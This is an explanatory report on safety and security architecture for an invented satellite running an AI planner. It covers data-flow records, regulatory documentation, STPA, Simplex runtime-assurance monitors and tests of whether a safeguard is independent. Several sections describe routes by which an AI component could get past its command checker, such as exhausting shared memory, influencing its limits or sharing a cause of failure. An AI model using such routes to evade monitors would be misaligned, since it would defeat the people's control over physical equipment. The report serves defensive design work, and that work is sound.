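The record for a flow needs five entries: the identity under which the sender acts; the privileges of that identity; who issued its key or account and who can revoke it; how the receiver authenticates the message and which layer checks it; and whether the receiver treats the content as data or as a command.

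Flows 5 and 6 on the satellite are useful to compare because they run over the same radio link and look alike on the drawing. The satellite and the details below are invented.

| Entry | Flow 5: approved sequences | Flow 6: new limits |
|---|---|---|
| Acting identity | Mission control, under its uplink key | Mission control, under the same uplink key |
| Privileges | Submit sequences to the command checker | Overwrite any value in the limits file |
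| Issue and revocation | The mission's security officer loaded the key before launch and can revoke it with a separate recovery key | The same |
| Authentication | The satellite's radio software verifies a code that mission control computes from the message, a counter and the key | The same |
| Data or command | A command, which the checker compares with the limits | Data, but it determines which commands the checker accepts |

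Only someone with the key can compute the right code, and the counter prevents an attacker from recording a valid message and resending it later.

The table shows a problem that is not visible in the drawing. Whoever controls mission control can raise a limit through flow 6 and then send a sequence through flow 5 that only the new limit allows. Both messages carry a valid code, and the command checker accepts the sequence because it is now within the limits. The team could issue a second key for the limits file and keep it outside mission control, although that alone would not make the checker independent.

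The operator's identity also doesn't reach the satellite. The operator logs in to mission control with a personal account, but the satellite can identify only the uplink key, so its logs cannot record who approved a sequence, or whether anyone did. If that matters, the operator could sign each sequence and the satellite could verify the signature.

Revocation is slow because the order has to reach the satellite by radio. It also depends on the recovery key. Without one, nobody could command the satellite once the uplink key was revoked, so the team might hesitate to revoke it even after a theft. The recovery key is therefore powerful enough to need its own record.

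The authentication entry also has a gap. The radio software checks messages from the ground, but the planner's proposals on flow 8 start onboard and never pass through the radio. The command checker therefore can't use the code on flow 5 to tell whether a proposal came from the planner.

A few of these entries are short enough to go on the drawing itself:

```
      GROUND         |            ONBOARD
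                     |
(         ) ---5: command, key U---> (Command checker)
( Mission )          |                       ^
( control )          |                       7
(         )          |                       |
(         ) ---6: data, key U------>   =Limits file=
```

Anyone who sees the letter U twice can ask why one key does both jobs.

Full records for all 18 flows would have 90 entries, and a large commercial system could need several hundred. A team with little time could start with the flows that cross a boundary, then add any flow that changes what another component will accept or do. The second rule adds flow 3, which the first would leave out.

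### Where each component runs

The diagram should also show where every component is located, because the same program poses different risks in orbit and on the ground. Besides the name of the place, an assessor needs to know who can change the component there, what the component does when it loses its link, and how soon a person could intervene.

Suppose the satellite circles the Earth every 95 minutes and is within range of a ground station for 10 minutes of each orbit. The link is down for the other 85 minutes, or 89% of the time, so nobody on the ground can see what the satellite is doing or send it anything.

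The worst moment for a fault is just after a contact ends. The staff learn of it 85 minutes later, when the next contact begins. If they need d minutes to understand the telemetry and send a command, the longest wait is:

- 85 + d minutes, if d is 10 or less
- 85 + 95 = 180 minutes, if d is more than 10 but no more than 95, because the contact ends before they are ready

Staff can therefore act within an hour and a half if they need five minutes, but may take three hours if they need 20. A written procedure that helps staff decide within the 10-minute window could improve safety more than a faster computer would.

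These figures assume a contact on every orbit, which usually requires several ground stations or one near a pole. The Earth turns about 24 degrees during each orbit, so a single station elsewhere will be out of contact with the satellite for several orbits in a row. If it misses six contacts in a row, the gap grows to 85 + 6 × 95 = 655 minutes, or almost 11 hours. The diagram should give the longest gap, since an average would hide it.

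| Place | Who can change the components | What happens when the link drops | How soon a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard | The operator, through new limits; the training pipeline, through new models; anyone who controls mission control | The planner keeps proposing manoeuvres, using the last model, and the checker uses the last limits | Within 90 minutes if staff need five minutes, or 180 if they need 20 |
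| Ground | Mission staff; the supplier, through its support link | Mission control holds approved sequences until the next contact | Within minutes, if someone is on shift |
| Cloud | The mission's developers; the cloud provider's administrators | The pipeline trains on the data it has, and finished models wait | Within minutes for the pipeline, but not for a model already in orbit |

Nobody can visit the satellite to repair it, so maintainers have to correct its components over the same radio link an attacker would use. Li, Novruzov and colleagues (2026), in *AegisSat*, also consider satellites that rent computing capacity to customers. They assume an attacker with a legitimate customer account who uploads his own AI model to the shared hardware. If the invented satellite offered such a service, its customers would belong in the first row. Li and colleagues list dozens of projects that ran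 AI on the kind of hardware satellites use, and found none that systematically addressed platform security. They propose authenticated updates and a way to restore earlier versions, both of which matter for maintenance access.

The entry "keeps proposing manoeuvres" records a design choice that the assessor would not see if the drawing left it out. The team could instead restrict the planner to pointing the camera while the satellite is out of contact, and let the thrusters run only sequences that an operator has approved. A faulty planner could then do less damage, but the satellite could not avoid an object that appeared between contacts. The better option depends on how often late warnings occur and how far the team trusts the command checker.

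Losing the link can also create flows that don't exist in normal operation. In the wildfire example of Gizzi and colleagues, the first satellite contacts the second because it cannot reach the ground. A diagram of normal operations would omit that request, even though the request lets one machine direct another while no person is watching. The same satellite chooses whether to save, send down or delete each image, and its option to save lasts 20 seconds. Even during a contact, an operator would have to act very quickly to overrule that choice.

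On the ground, the main risk from a dropped link is that an approval goes out of date. An operator may approve an avoidance manoeuvre just after a contact ends, and by the next contact the warning service may have revised its estimate of where the other object will be. Mission control should discard the old sequence, but it can only do so if the sequence has an expiry time. The record for flow 5 is a good place to specify that time.

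Allocation affects an AI system's performance as well as its safety. Help Net Security's *Rethinking AI security architectures beyond Earth* reports on a study of AI that detects attacks on satellite fleets. In a centralised design, the AI is trained and run on the ground. In a distributed design, training stays on the ground but the model runs onboard, as the planner does. In a federated design, each satellite trains on its own data and shares only the changes to its model. In simulations, centralised training reached the target accuracy about thirteen times faster than the largest federated fleet, but the centralised system responded more slowly, and its delay increased with fleet size.

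The federated design changes who can alter a component, because every satellite in the fleet can influence the model on every other one. Li and colleagues warn that unverified updates could spread between satellites this way. On an architecture diagram, the distributed and federated designs could look almost identical, with a box labelled "model" on each satellite and a line to the ground. According to Noam Schmitt, a co-author of the study, no major company was running AI onboard its satellites at the time, so few assessors will have had practice with either design.

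### What regulators may demand

A company will probably produce these records only if an assessor can demand them. The European Union and the FDA have taken different approaches. The invented satellite is not a medical device and probably would not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but the two sets of requirements show how much a regulator can ask about an architecture.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the documentation to include at least the items listed in Annex IV and to be clear and comprehensive enough for authorities to assess whether the system complies. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm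 Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires providers to describe how the software components "build on or feed into each other", how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, and what hardware it runs on. They must also describe the cybersecurity measures and the arrangements for human oversight. *Annex IV* does not require a data-flow diagram. The only pictures it mentions are photographs or illustrations of a product that contains the AI, showing its exterior, markings and internal layout. A provider could therefore try to describe the architecture in a few paragraphs, though an authority could object that this isn't clear and comprehensive. Smaller companies may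 use a simplified form, which the bodies that certify systems have to accept, so how much these companies disclose will depend on how the form is designed.

The FDA's guidance covers the cybersecurity of medical devices and goes into much more detail. It is not binding, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in other ways. The current edition dates from February 2026. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, explains that the agency reissued it to replace references to its old quality rules with references to the new ones. The FDA recommends at least four architecture views, each with diagrams and explanatory text:

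- The global system view shows the device and all its connections, including cloud services, hospital networks and update servers.
- The multi-patient harm view covers attacks that could affect many patients at once, for instance by restarting every bedside monitor on a network.
- The updatability and patchability view follows a software update from the manufacturer's server to the device.
- The security use case views cover each function through which a compromise could make the device unsafe or ineffective, in states such as standby and delivering therapy.

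A manufacturer that leaves out a view should explain why. This rule is useful to any assessor because an explanation can be challenged. The detail required depends on the risk, so a device with a single USB port needs far fewer drawings than one that connects to the cloud.

An appendix lists what the FDA wants to know about each communication path, and the list resembles the record for flows 5 and 6. The FDA also asks about unused interfaces and about functions that are built in but switched off.

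| Question | Annex IV of the AI Act | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but it is current now |
| Who acts, and with what privileges? | Not listed | Accounts, privileges and user roles |
| How does the receiver authenticate a message? | Only under "cybersecurity measures" | The mechanism, where verification happens, and how both ends get their keys |
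| Who issues and revokes credentials? | Not listed | How each credential is generated, stored, transferred and maintained; revocation is not listed separately |
| Is the content data or a command? | Not listed | Data, code or commands, for each path |
| Where does each part run? | The hardware on which the system runs | Every device, application, network and server |
| What happens when the link drops? | Not listed | Behaviour when a connection breaks, and how well each component can work alone |
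| How soon can a person intervene? | Human oversight measures, with no time stated | Only how long it takes to fix known vulnerabilities |

Both regulators' coverage is weakest in the last row. A manufacturer could follow every FDA recommendation about a communication path without calculating a figure like the 180 minutes above. That may be reasonable for a bedside monitor with a nurse nearby, but it is a serious gap for a system that acts on its own while out of contact.

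The uplink key shows why the level of detail matters. To answer the FDA's list, the satellite team would have to state which key authenticates each path and what that key permits, so a reviewer could find the double use of key U. Under Annex IV, the team could write only that it authenticates all commands to the satellite. That would be true, but the assessor would still have to think to ask whether the same key can change the limits.

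## The view that it should show control, monitoring and recovery

A team could complete a record for each of the 18 flows, with secure keys and narrow privileges, and still lose the satellite. Safety engineers have studied many accidents in which every component worked as designed and every command came from someone authorized to give it. They want a diagram to show who can command what, what feedback returns, and how the system recovers from a bad command.

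The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on the legs detected touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software wasn't supposed to be running when the legs unfolded, but its programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

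### Accidents as a control problem

Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas accept that this worked well enough for electromechanical equipment, but they object that software and people do not fail at random, and that many accidents come from interactions between components that have not failed. They instead treat safety as a control problem. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by instructing the pilots and watching what the aircraft do.

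Their method is STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. The analyst then draws a control structure, looks for commands that could cause a hazard, and works out why a person or program might give them. A control structure consists of loops, and each loop has these parts:

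- A controller is a person or program that makes decisions to achieve a goal.
- A control action is a command from the controller to whatever it controls.
- Feedback is the information that comes back about the effect.
- A process model is the controller's picture of the thing it controls, which may be wrong.

Missing feedback can cause damage that looks like a fault in a component. At the University of Graz, the pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly at the nose when it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Adding the dip was a better solution than fitting stronger pedals, which would have hidden the problem.

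Command arrows point down and feedback arrows point up, so a higher position means more authority. The arrows do not represent cables, and a command arrow does not mean that the receiver obeys.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, and some of the comparisons come from workshops devoted to it, so independent results would be more convincing.

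### The satellite as a control structure

The redrawn satellite diagram leaves out the data stores. It also leaves out the warning service and the drafting model, because they inform the operator but have no authority to command anything. Curly brackets mark the physical process at the bottom, which the data-flow diagram did not include.

```
  [Operator]              [Supplier]            (Training pipeline)
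   |      ^                |      ^                |         ^
approve telemetry       update   logs          new model   images
   v      |                v      |                v         |
(                         Mission control                         )
   |            |                  |                         ^
sequence     limits            new model                     |
   |            |                  v                         |
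   |            |              (Planner)                     |
   |            |               |     ^                      |
   |            |           proposal readings            telemetry
   v            v               v     |                      |
(         Command checker         )   |                      |
                |                     |                      |
        accepted command              |                      |
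                v                     |                      |
(                         Flight control                          )
                |                     ^
             firing                motion
                v                     |
{                    Satellite's path and fuel                    }
```

The most serious hazard is that the satellite passes too close to another object, and the drawing shows a way this can happen that the data-flow diagram does not. The operator and the planner can both fire the thrusters, but no arrow carries the operator's commands to the planner. Suppose the operator approves a burn that raises the orbit to avoid an object. The planner's readings then show the satellite above its usual orbit, so it proposes a burn to bring it back. Both burns are within the limits, so the command checker accepts them. The satellite returns to the object's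 path, although no component has failed and no attacker is involved.

The data-flow diagram shows the two arrows into the checker, flows 5 and 8, but not that they compete for the same thrusters. The planner also looks complete because it has an input and an output. Leveson and Thomas say that a control structure can make this kind of flaw obvious, where several controllers can send conflicting commands to one component and there is no way to resolve the conflict. The team could fix it by having the checker refuse the planner's burns during an avoidance manoeuvre.

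The checker also has no arrow going up, so if it refuses the operator's sequence, the operator has to infer the refusal from telemetry that shows no burn. A report of each refusal would be easy to add.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

STPA asks the same four questions about every control action. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example for a thruster burn |
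|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The operator sends no avoidance burn although an object is approaching |
| The controller gives it | The planner burns back towards the usual orbit during an avoidance manoeuvre |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The thrusters fire before the satellite has finished turning |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A burn continues after the satellite has reached its new orbit |

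Each entry has to state the circumstances, because no team would build in a command that was always unsafe. An entry is needed even if a safeguard already exists. The command checker might stop a burn that lasts too long, but analysts using STPA assume the worst case, in which the safeguard doesn't work or doesn't suit the situation. Analysts use STRIDE to identify what an attacker could do to each element, whereas these questions apply equally to an attacker, a tired operator and a badly trained model.

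### Simplex and runtime assurance

An analysis on paper cannot prevent every unsafe command, especially when the controller is a neural network that nobody can test in every situation. In the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to use such a controller safely. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, explains that Sha's Simplex architecture switches between a complex, high-performance subsystem and a simple, high-assurance one. The combined system has the features of the first and the safety of the second.

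Engineers often tried to make programs more reliable by building several different versions. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of Sha's paper, Foo reports Sha's finding that splitting a budget among versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. A simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions going matters more. By this reasoning, a second neural network would be a poor backup for the planner.

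Runtime assurance is the wider name for designs that check a controller's commands while the system is running. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, divide a Simplex design into a primary controller, a monitor, a backup controller and the logic that switches between them. The satellite's command checker does part of this work already, but it judges one command at a time and has nothing to send in place of a command it refuses. With the missing parts added, the planner's path would look like this:

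```
(Planner) --> (Command checker) --proposal--+--> (        )

|    ( Switch ) --> (Flight control)
(Backup controller) -------safe command-----|--> (        )

|        ^

v        |
 sensor readings ----------------------> (Monitor)--trip
```

It works in five steps:

1. The planner proposes a command, and the command checker compares it with the limits.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the satellite if flight control carries the command out.
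3. If the backup controller could still keep the satellite safe from that state, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise the switch discards the command and sends the backup controller's command.
5. The backup controller stays in charge until the system meets a condition for releasing it.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) applies the same division to spacecraft docking, so that designers can isolate unverified components.

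The third step is stricter than checking that nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no driver could save it. In general, a craft that approaches an obstacle at speed v and can slow down at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. A satellite closing on another at 1 metre per second, with thrusters that slow it by 0.01 metres per second every second, needs 1/0.02 = 50 metres. A monitor that waits until the gap is 40 metres has waited too long. (This treats the motion as a straight line, which is only a rough guide in orbit.)

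If the satellite starts in a state the backup can handle, and the switch passes only commands that lead to another such state, the backup can always take over. This argument does not depend on the planner, so the team can install a new model from the training pipeline without verifying the monitor again. However, the argument relies on the prediction, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system departs significantly from the mathematical model. They also say that runtime assurance should not replace all confidence in the primary controller.

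Engineers disagree about how simple the backup has to be. Some put most of their effort into verifying the backup, the monitor and the switch. Others let an unverified program propose escape routes, as long as the monitor checks each one and the system keeps the last route that passed. The second design relies more on the monitor, so an assessor needs to see from the diagram which design the team chose.

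### The timing condition

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the danger early enough and radioed three times for him to recover, but those commands could reach the controls only through the unconscious pilot. As the third call went out, an onboard runtime assurance system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

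A safeguard has to satisfy a simple condition:

detection time + switching time + recovery time < time until harm

The figures in this example of a satellite thruster manoeuvre are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. A faulty update makes the planner propose one short burn after another, each within the checker's limits. Together the burns use 0.5 grams of fuel per second. The tank holds 2 kilograms, and the team has decided that a single fault may waste at most 60 grams. The time until harm is therefore 60/0.5 = 120 seconds.

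The monitor adds up the planner's burn time in each orbit and trips when the total reaches 30 seconds. Closing the valves takes 4 seconds. If the monitor is on the ground, telemetry takes 2 seconds to reach it, and an operator needs 5 minutes to understand the problem and send a command. The last row uses the 85-minute gap between contacts from the previous section.

| Monitor | Detection | Switching | Recovery | Total | Fuel lost |
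|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard, automatic | 30 s | 1 s | 4 s | 35 s | 17.5 g |
| Ground, automatic, during a contact | 32 s | 3 s | 4 s | 39 s | 19.5 g |
| Ground, with an operator, during a contact | 32 s | 300 s | 4 s | 336 s | 168 g |
| Ground, with an operator, if the fault starts as a contact ends | 5,100 s | 300 s | 4 s | 5,404 s | The whole tank |

The onboard monitor meets the condition with 85 seconds to spare. An operator on the ground does not meet it, even when the satellite is in range. An automatic ground monitor can meet it, but only while the satellite is in range. In the worst case, the tank is empty after 4,000 seconds, about 18 minutes before anyone on the ground could know.

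This monitor therefore has to be onboard. A monitor for a battery that loses capacity over several months can stay on the ground, where it is easier to repair. The diagram should show each monitor's location and total response time beside the time until harm, so an assessor can compare the two times.

Boeing (2026) has announced a prototype that runs a small language model on space-grade hardware, for use on spacecraft that are out of contact with the ground. The company wants it to detect unusual behaviour and carry out limited, tested actions without waiting for instructions. Boeing was still defining the safety rules when it announced the prototype. The tested actions resemble a backup controller, but if the language model chose among them, it would be a complex component where Simplex uses a simple one.

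### The recovery path

Closing the valves stops the satellite from wasting fuel, but its planner is still faulty. A recovery path is the route a system takes to a safe state and then back to service. A diagram should show four things about it.

| Entry | Satellite |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The planner's burns reach 30 seconds in one orbit, or the monitor loses its sensor readings |
| Safe state | Thrusters off, solar panels towards the Sun, radio listening |
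| Who authorises the return | The operator, after reviewing the telemetry |
| Known-good model | The last version that flew for 30 days without a trip, with the limits file from the same date |

The safe state depends on the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in an orbit that avoids the other craft. The satellite's safe state has to last until the next contact, which could be almost 11 hours away if there is only one ground station and it is badly placed. During that time the satellite cannot avoid an approaching object, because its thrusters are off.

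A safe state can also be dangerous in itself. Japan lost its Hitomi satellite in 2016 after the satellite entered a safe-hold mode with incorrect parameters. A team should test a system's safe state as thoroughly as its normal operation.

Two monitors may also trigger conflicting responses. On the satellite, one could signal the thrusters to shut off to save fuel while another signals them to fire to avoid a collision. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if that means crossing a less important boundary. The diagram should show which monitor has priority.

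Returning control to the primary controller needs particular care. In an unlatched design, the primary controller resumes as soon as the readings are back within bounds. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until the system meets a separate condition, such as a person's approval. Auto GCAS releases the aircraft once it is clear of the ground, which makes sense because pilots usually remain capable of flying. But a faulty model would repeat its mistake. If the satellite's monitor released the planner at the start of every orbit, each orbit would waste 17.5 grams of propellant, and the tank would be empty after 114 orbits, or about seven and a half days, even though every trip of the monitor met the timing condition.

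The diagram should also show how the operator's approval reaches the satellite. The approval passes through mission control, so anyone who controls mission control might be able to release the planner, and the safeguard may not be independent.

The entry for the known-good model shows a gap in the original design, whose model store supplies only the current model. The team needs a second store onboard for the earlier version, because sending a large model in 10-minute contacts could take many orbits. The earlier version may contain the same fault if the bad training data entered the archive before anyone noticed, so the path also needs a branch in which the satellite flies without the planner and follows only sequences from the ground.

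### What nine agencies ask for

In December 2025 nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, dams and power stations. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work with its Australian counterpart. The guidance is voluntary and addresses the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It uses the Purdue model, a common way to arrange industrial computers in levels from the equipment up to the business offices.

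| Level | What it contains | Where AI fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | They supply data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Predictive models that warn operators of early equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predictive maintenance and recommendations to operators |
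| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse exported data |

The table describes established and potential uses, not what is allowed. But CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. An Earth-observation satellite fits the Purdue model only loosely. The planner would be at about level 1, although it proposes movements, which goes beyond any example in the table. The drafting model is a language model that helps with collision avoidance, well below the level where CISA expects language models. The operator formally makes the decision, but an operator who approves every draft leaves much of the decision to the model.

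For oversight, CISA asks owners to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and to log their inputs and outputs. The logs should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. Owners should define a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, so they know when to restore from a backup. They should also involve people in critical decisions and know how often the AI raises false alarms.

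CISA wants AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations. It advises owners to set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should also document how to bypass or replace the AI, include its failures in their safety procedures and incident plans, and train staff to work without it. The satellite's branch without a planner follows this advice, as long as someone on the team can still write a sequence by hand.

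The advice on human involvement is harder to apply. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but it also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In the thruster example, an operator who approves each burn beforehand can prevent the loss, but one who watches and intervenes is more than three minutes too slow, even during a contact. The guidance recommends safety thresholds and alternative sensors as points where people can step in, but it doesn't recommend comparing response times with the time until harm, so an owner could follow it closely and still have a monitor that reacts too late.

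### What monitors cost and what they miss

A monitor sometimes trips when nothing is wrong. If one orbit in 1,000 causes a false trip, the satellite will have about 28 false trips in five years. With one real fault in the same period, 28 of 29 trips would be false, and staff might start to release the planner without reviewing the trip. Each false trip also interrupts the planner until an operator reviews it, which could take an hour and a half or more.

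The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to decide that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

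The satellite team has a similar choice. Raising the trip point from 30 to 90 seconds of burning would bring the total response to 95 seconds, which still meets the condition. It would probably cause fewer false trips, but a real fault would waste another 30 grams of fuel.

Limits can also be too conservative. It is hard to calculate in advance every state from which a complex system could recover, so engineers often use a much smaller set. The monitor then blocks manoeuvres that would have been safe. Simulating the recovery onboard allows a larger set, but it needs computing power that radiation-tolerant hardware may not have, and long forecasts are more sensitive to errors. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying. If the satellite had such a setting, the team would have to record who could change it.

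Some failures leave a system without its monitor. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, because with bad navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is sensible, but it leaves the pilot without automatic protection, so a diagram that always shows the monitor as active would be misleading.

Other hazards are beyond any monitor because no sensor measures them or nobody can state them as a limit. A monitor that relied on the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors would have received the same false signal as the software. The satellite team should list such hazards as well, with "none" in the column for the monitor:

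| Hazard | Time until harm | Monitor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner fires the thrusters again and again | 120 s | Onboard, counts burn time | 35 s |
| The battery loses capacity | Months | Ground, compares charge over time | Days |
| The operator approves a needless burn | Once the burn starts | None, because the burn is within every limit | None |
| An object that nobody tracks approaches | Unknown | None, because no sensor onboard can detect it | None |

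## What makes a safeguard in the command path independent

The response times in the previous section assume that the monitor still works when the planner has gone wrong. Engineers disagree about how much separation this requires. Some count any second check as a safeguard, including extra lines in the same program or a second language model that reviews the first one's output. Such checks are easy to add and catch some mistakes. People who work in functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with automatic protection for dangerous machinery, generally count a safeguard only if it is separate from whatever it guards against. They worry that a check may fail along with the thing it checks.

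### Anderson's reference monitor

Computer security has had a strict definition of a reliable check for more than 50 years. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported on a problem at the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Older defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but a shared computer also needed protection from malicious users with legitimate accounts, who could write and run programs on it. An AI agent is in a similar position because it has legitimate access to the system and nobody can fully predict what it will do.

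Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. He set three requirements for the hardware and software that do this job:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the system skips the monitor for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and someone has to verify them too. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For jobs such as input and output, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that protection switched off, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor because it had 200,000 to 300,000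 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and it was not tamper-proof, since testers had already broken into it.

Anderson gave little weight to tests that find nothing. Every known team of testers had broken into its target, but he pointed out that a failed attempt would still have left the system's security unknown.

Anderson's definition does not fully cover safety. He was worried about malice and assumed the hardware worked properly, since hardware faults had rarely affected security. A satellite's safeguard also has to keep working when the planner crashes or drains the battery.

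### Two tests on a graph

Anderson's first two requirements lead to two tests an assessor can do on paper. Both tests use a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that A can trigger or change something in B. A data-flow diagram is a good start because most data flows let the sender affect the receiver in this way. The graph also needs arrows for influences that carry no data, such as one program using up memory that another needs.

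- **Removal test:** Erase the safeguard. No route may remain from the AI to the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world.
- **Reach test:** With the safeguard still erased, no route may lead from the AI to the safeguard's settings, inputs or power.

"Inputs" here means the information the safeguard uses to judge a proposal, not the proposal itself, which has to come from the AI. Routes through the safeguard don't count, because the safeguard has a chance to stop whatever travels along them. Neither test covers Anderson's third requirement, because arrows don't show how large or complicated a component is.

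The following graph shows the first drawing of the satellite with an x in place of the command checker. It leaves out the archive and the training pipeline, whose arrows lead only back to mission control.

```
Planner --8--> x                        x --9--> Flight control

Drafting model --2--> Operator --3--> Mission control

Mission control --5---> x
Mission control --6---> Limits file --7--> x
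Mission control --15--> Model store --16--> Planner
```

The drawing passes both tests for the planner. The planner's only outgoing arrow is flow 8, so without the checker it can reach neither flight control nor the limits file. The drawing also passes the removal test for the drafting model, because flow 9 is the only arrow into flight control. It passes the reach test for that model only if the drafts don't influence the limits the operator sets. Otherwise flows 2, 3 and 6 form a route from the drafting model to the limits file. For example, a draft could say that the manoeuvre needs a higher thrust limit, and the operator might raise it.

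The drawing also passes the reach test partly because it leaves out power, memory and processors, which an assessor needs to check on the architecture diagram. Suppose the planner and the checker run on the same onboard computer, and a fault makes the planner use all the memory, which disables the checker. Flight control acts only on commands the checker accepts, so the planner's faulty burns don't go through. But the operator's commands pass through the same checker, so the satellite can no longer avoid an approaching object.

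The drawing also omits the supplier's link. Outsiders can reach a safeguard, as attackers did in 2017 when they got into the safety controller of an industrial plant.

A safeguard's independence depends partly on its inputs. The monitor from the previous section takes the thrusters' burn time from sensor readings. Letting the planner report its own burns would be simpler, but if the planner miscounted them, it would waste fuel and the monitor would not detect the waste.

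### Shared causes

Two components can fail together even if neither influences the other. Suppose an engineer enters twice the satellite's true mass in a spreadsheet, and the team uses that figure both in the simulator that trains the planner and to calculate the checker's limits. The planner proposes burns that are too long, and the checker accepts them because its limits are too loose. The design still passes both tests, because they only involve following arrows forwards from the AI, and the engineer made the mistake before either component existed.

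A short formula shows how much this matters. Let r be the rate at which the AI issues hazardous commands. A fraction b of these commands comes from a cause that also defeats the safeguard, so all of them get through. The safeguard misses a fraction q of the rest. The rate of hazardous commands that reach the actuator is:

rb + r(1 − b)q = r(b + (1 − b)q)

The numbers in the table are invented. The AI issues 0.001 hazardous commands per hour, or one every 42 days on average, and q is 0.01.

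| Shared fraction b | Residual rate per hour | Average time between hazardous commands that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 11 years |
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 6 years |
| 0.1 | 0.00011 | 1 year |
| 1 | 0.001 | 42 days |

With b at 0.1, only one in ten hazardous commands comes from the shared cause, but the residual rate is still about 11 times what it would be with no shared cause. Improving the checker by cutting q from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the residual rate by only 7%, because the rate cannot fall below rb. Halving b lowers it by 45%.

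Ordinary testing tends to measure q and miss b. If testers make up 1,000 bad commands and the checker refuses 990, they have learned how well it handles the kinds of mistake they thought of. Testers who used the same spreadsheet to decide which commands were bad would also miss the wrong mass.

The formula also helps with the dispute over second checks. A check with b at 0.5 still stops almost half of the hazardous commands, so it is worth having if it is cheap. But a team that ignored b and claimed that only 1% got through would understate the true figure by a factor of about 50. Functional-safety engineers are right to refuse full credit for such a check, but that isn't a reason to remove it.

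When every step in a workflow has to work, shared causes of failure can make the workflow more reliable, because the failures fall on the same few runs. Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026), in *GraphFlow*, calculate that a ten-step workflow whose steps are each 90% reliable would finish only 35% of the time if the steps failed independently. They add that real results can be better or worse, partly because failures are correlated, as when several steps depend on a service that goes down. A safeguard has to work when something else has failed, so it is less useful if the same cause can disable both.

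A diagram can show where to look for shared causes, though it cannot give a value for b. The assessor traces the arrows backwards from the AI and from the safeguard and notes where the two routes meet. On the satellite they meet at mission control, which supplies both the planner's model and the checker's limits. An intruder there could both install a bad model and loosen the limits. The spreadsheet does not appear on the diagram because it isn't part of the running system, so the team has to list shared causes of that kind separately.

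Each safeguard could have a short record, as each flow does. The entries for the command checker are invented and include the shared computer and the spreadsheet.

| Entry | Command checker |
|---|---|
| Who can change its settings | Anyone who controls mission control |
| What it uses to judge a proposal | The limits file only, with no sensor readings |
| Processor and power | The same onboard computer as the planner |
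| What happens if it stops | Flight control receives no commands, including the operator's |
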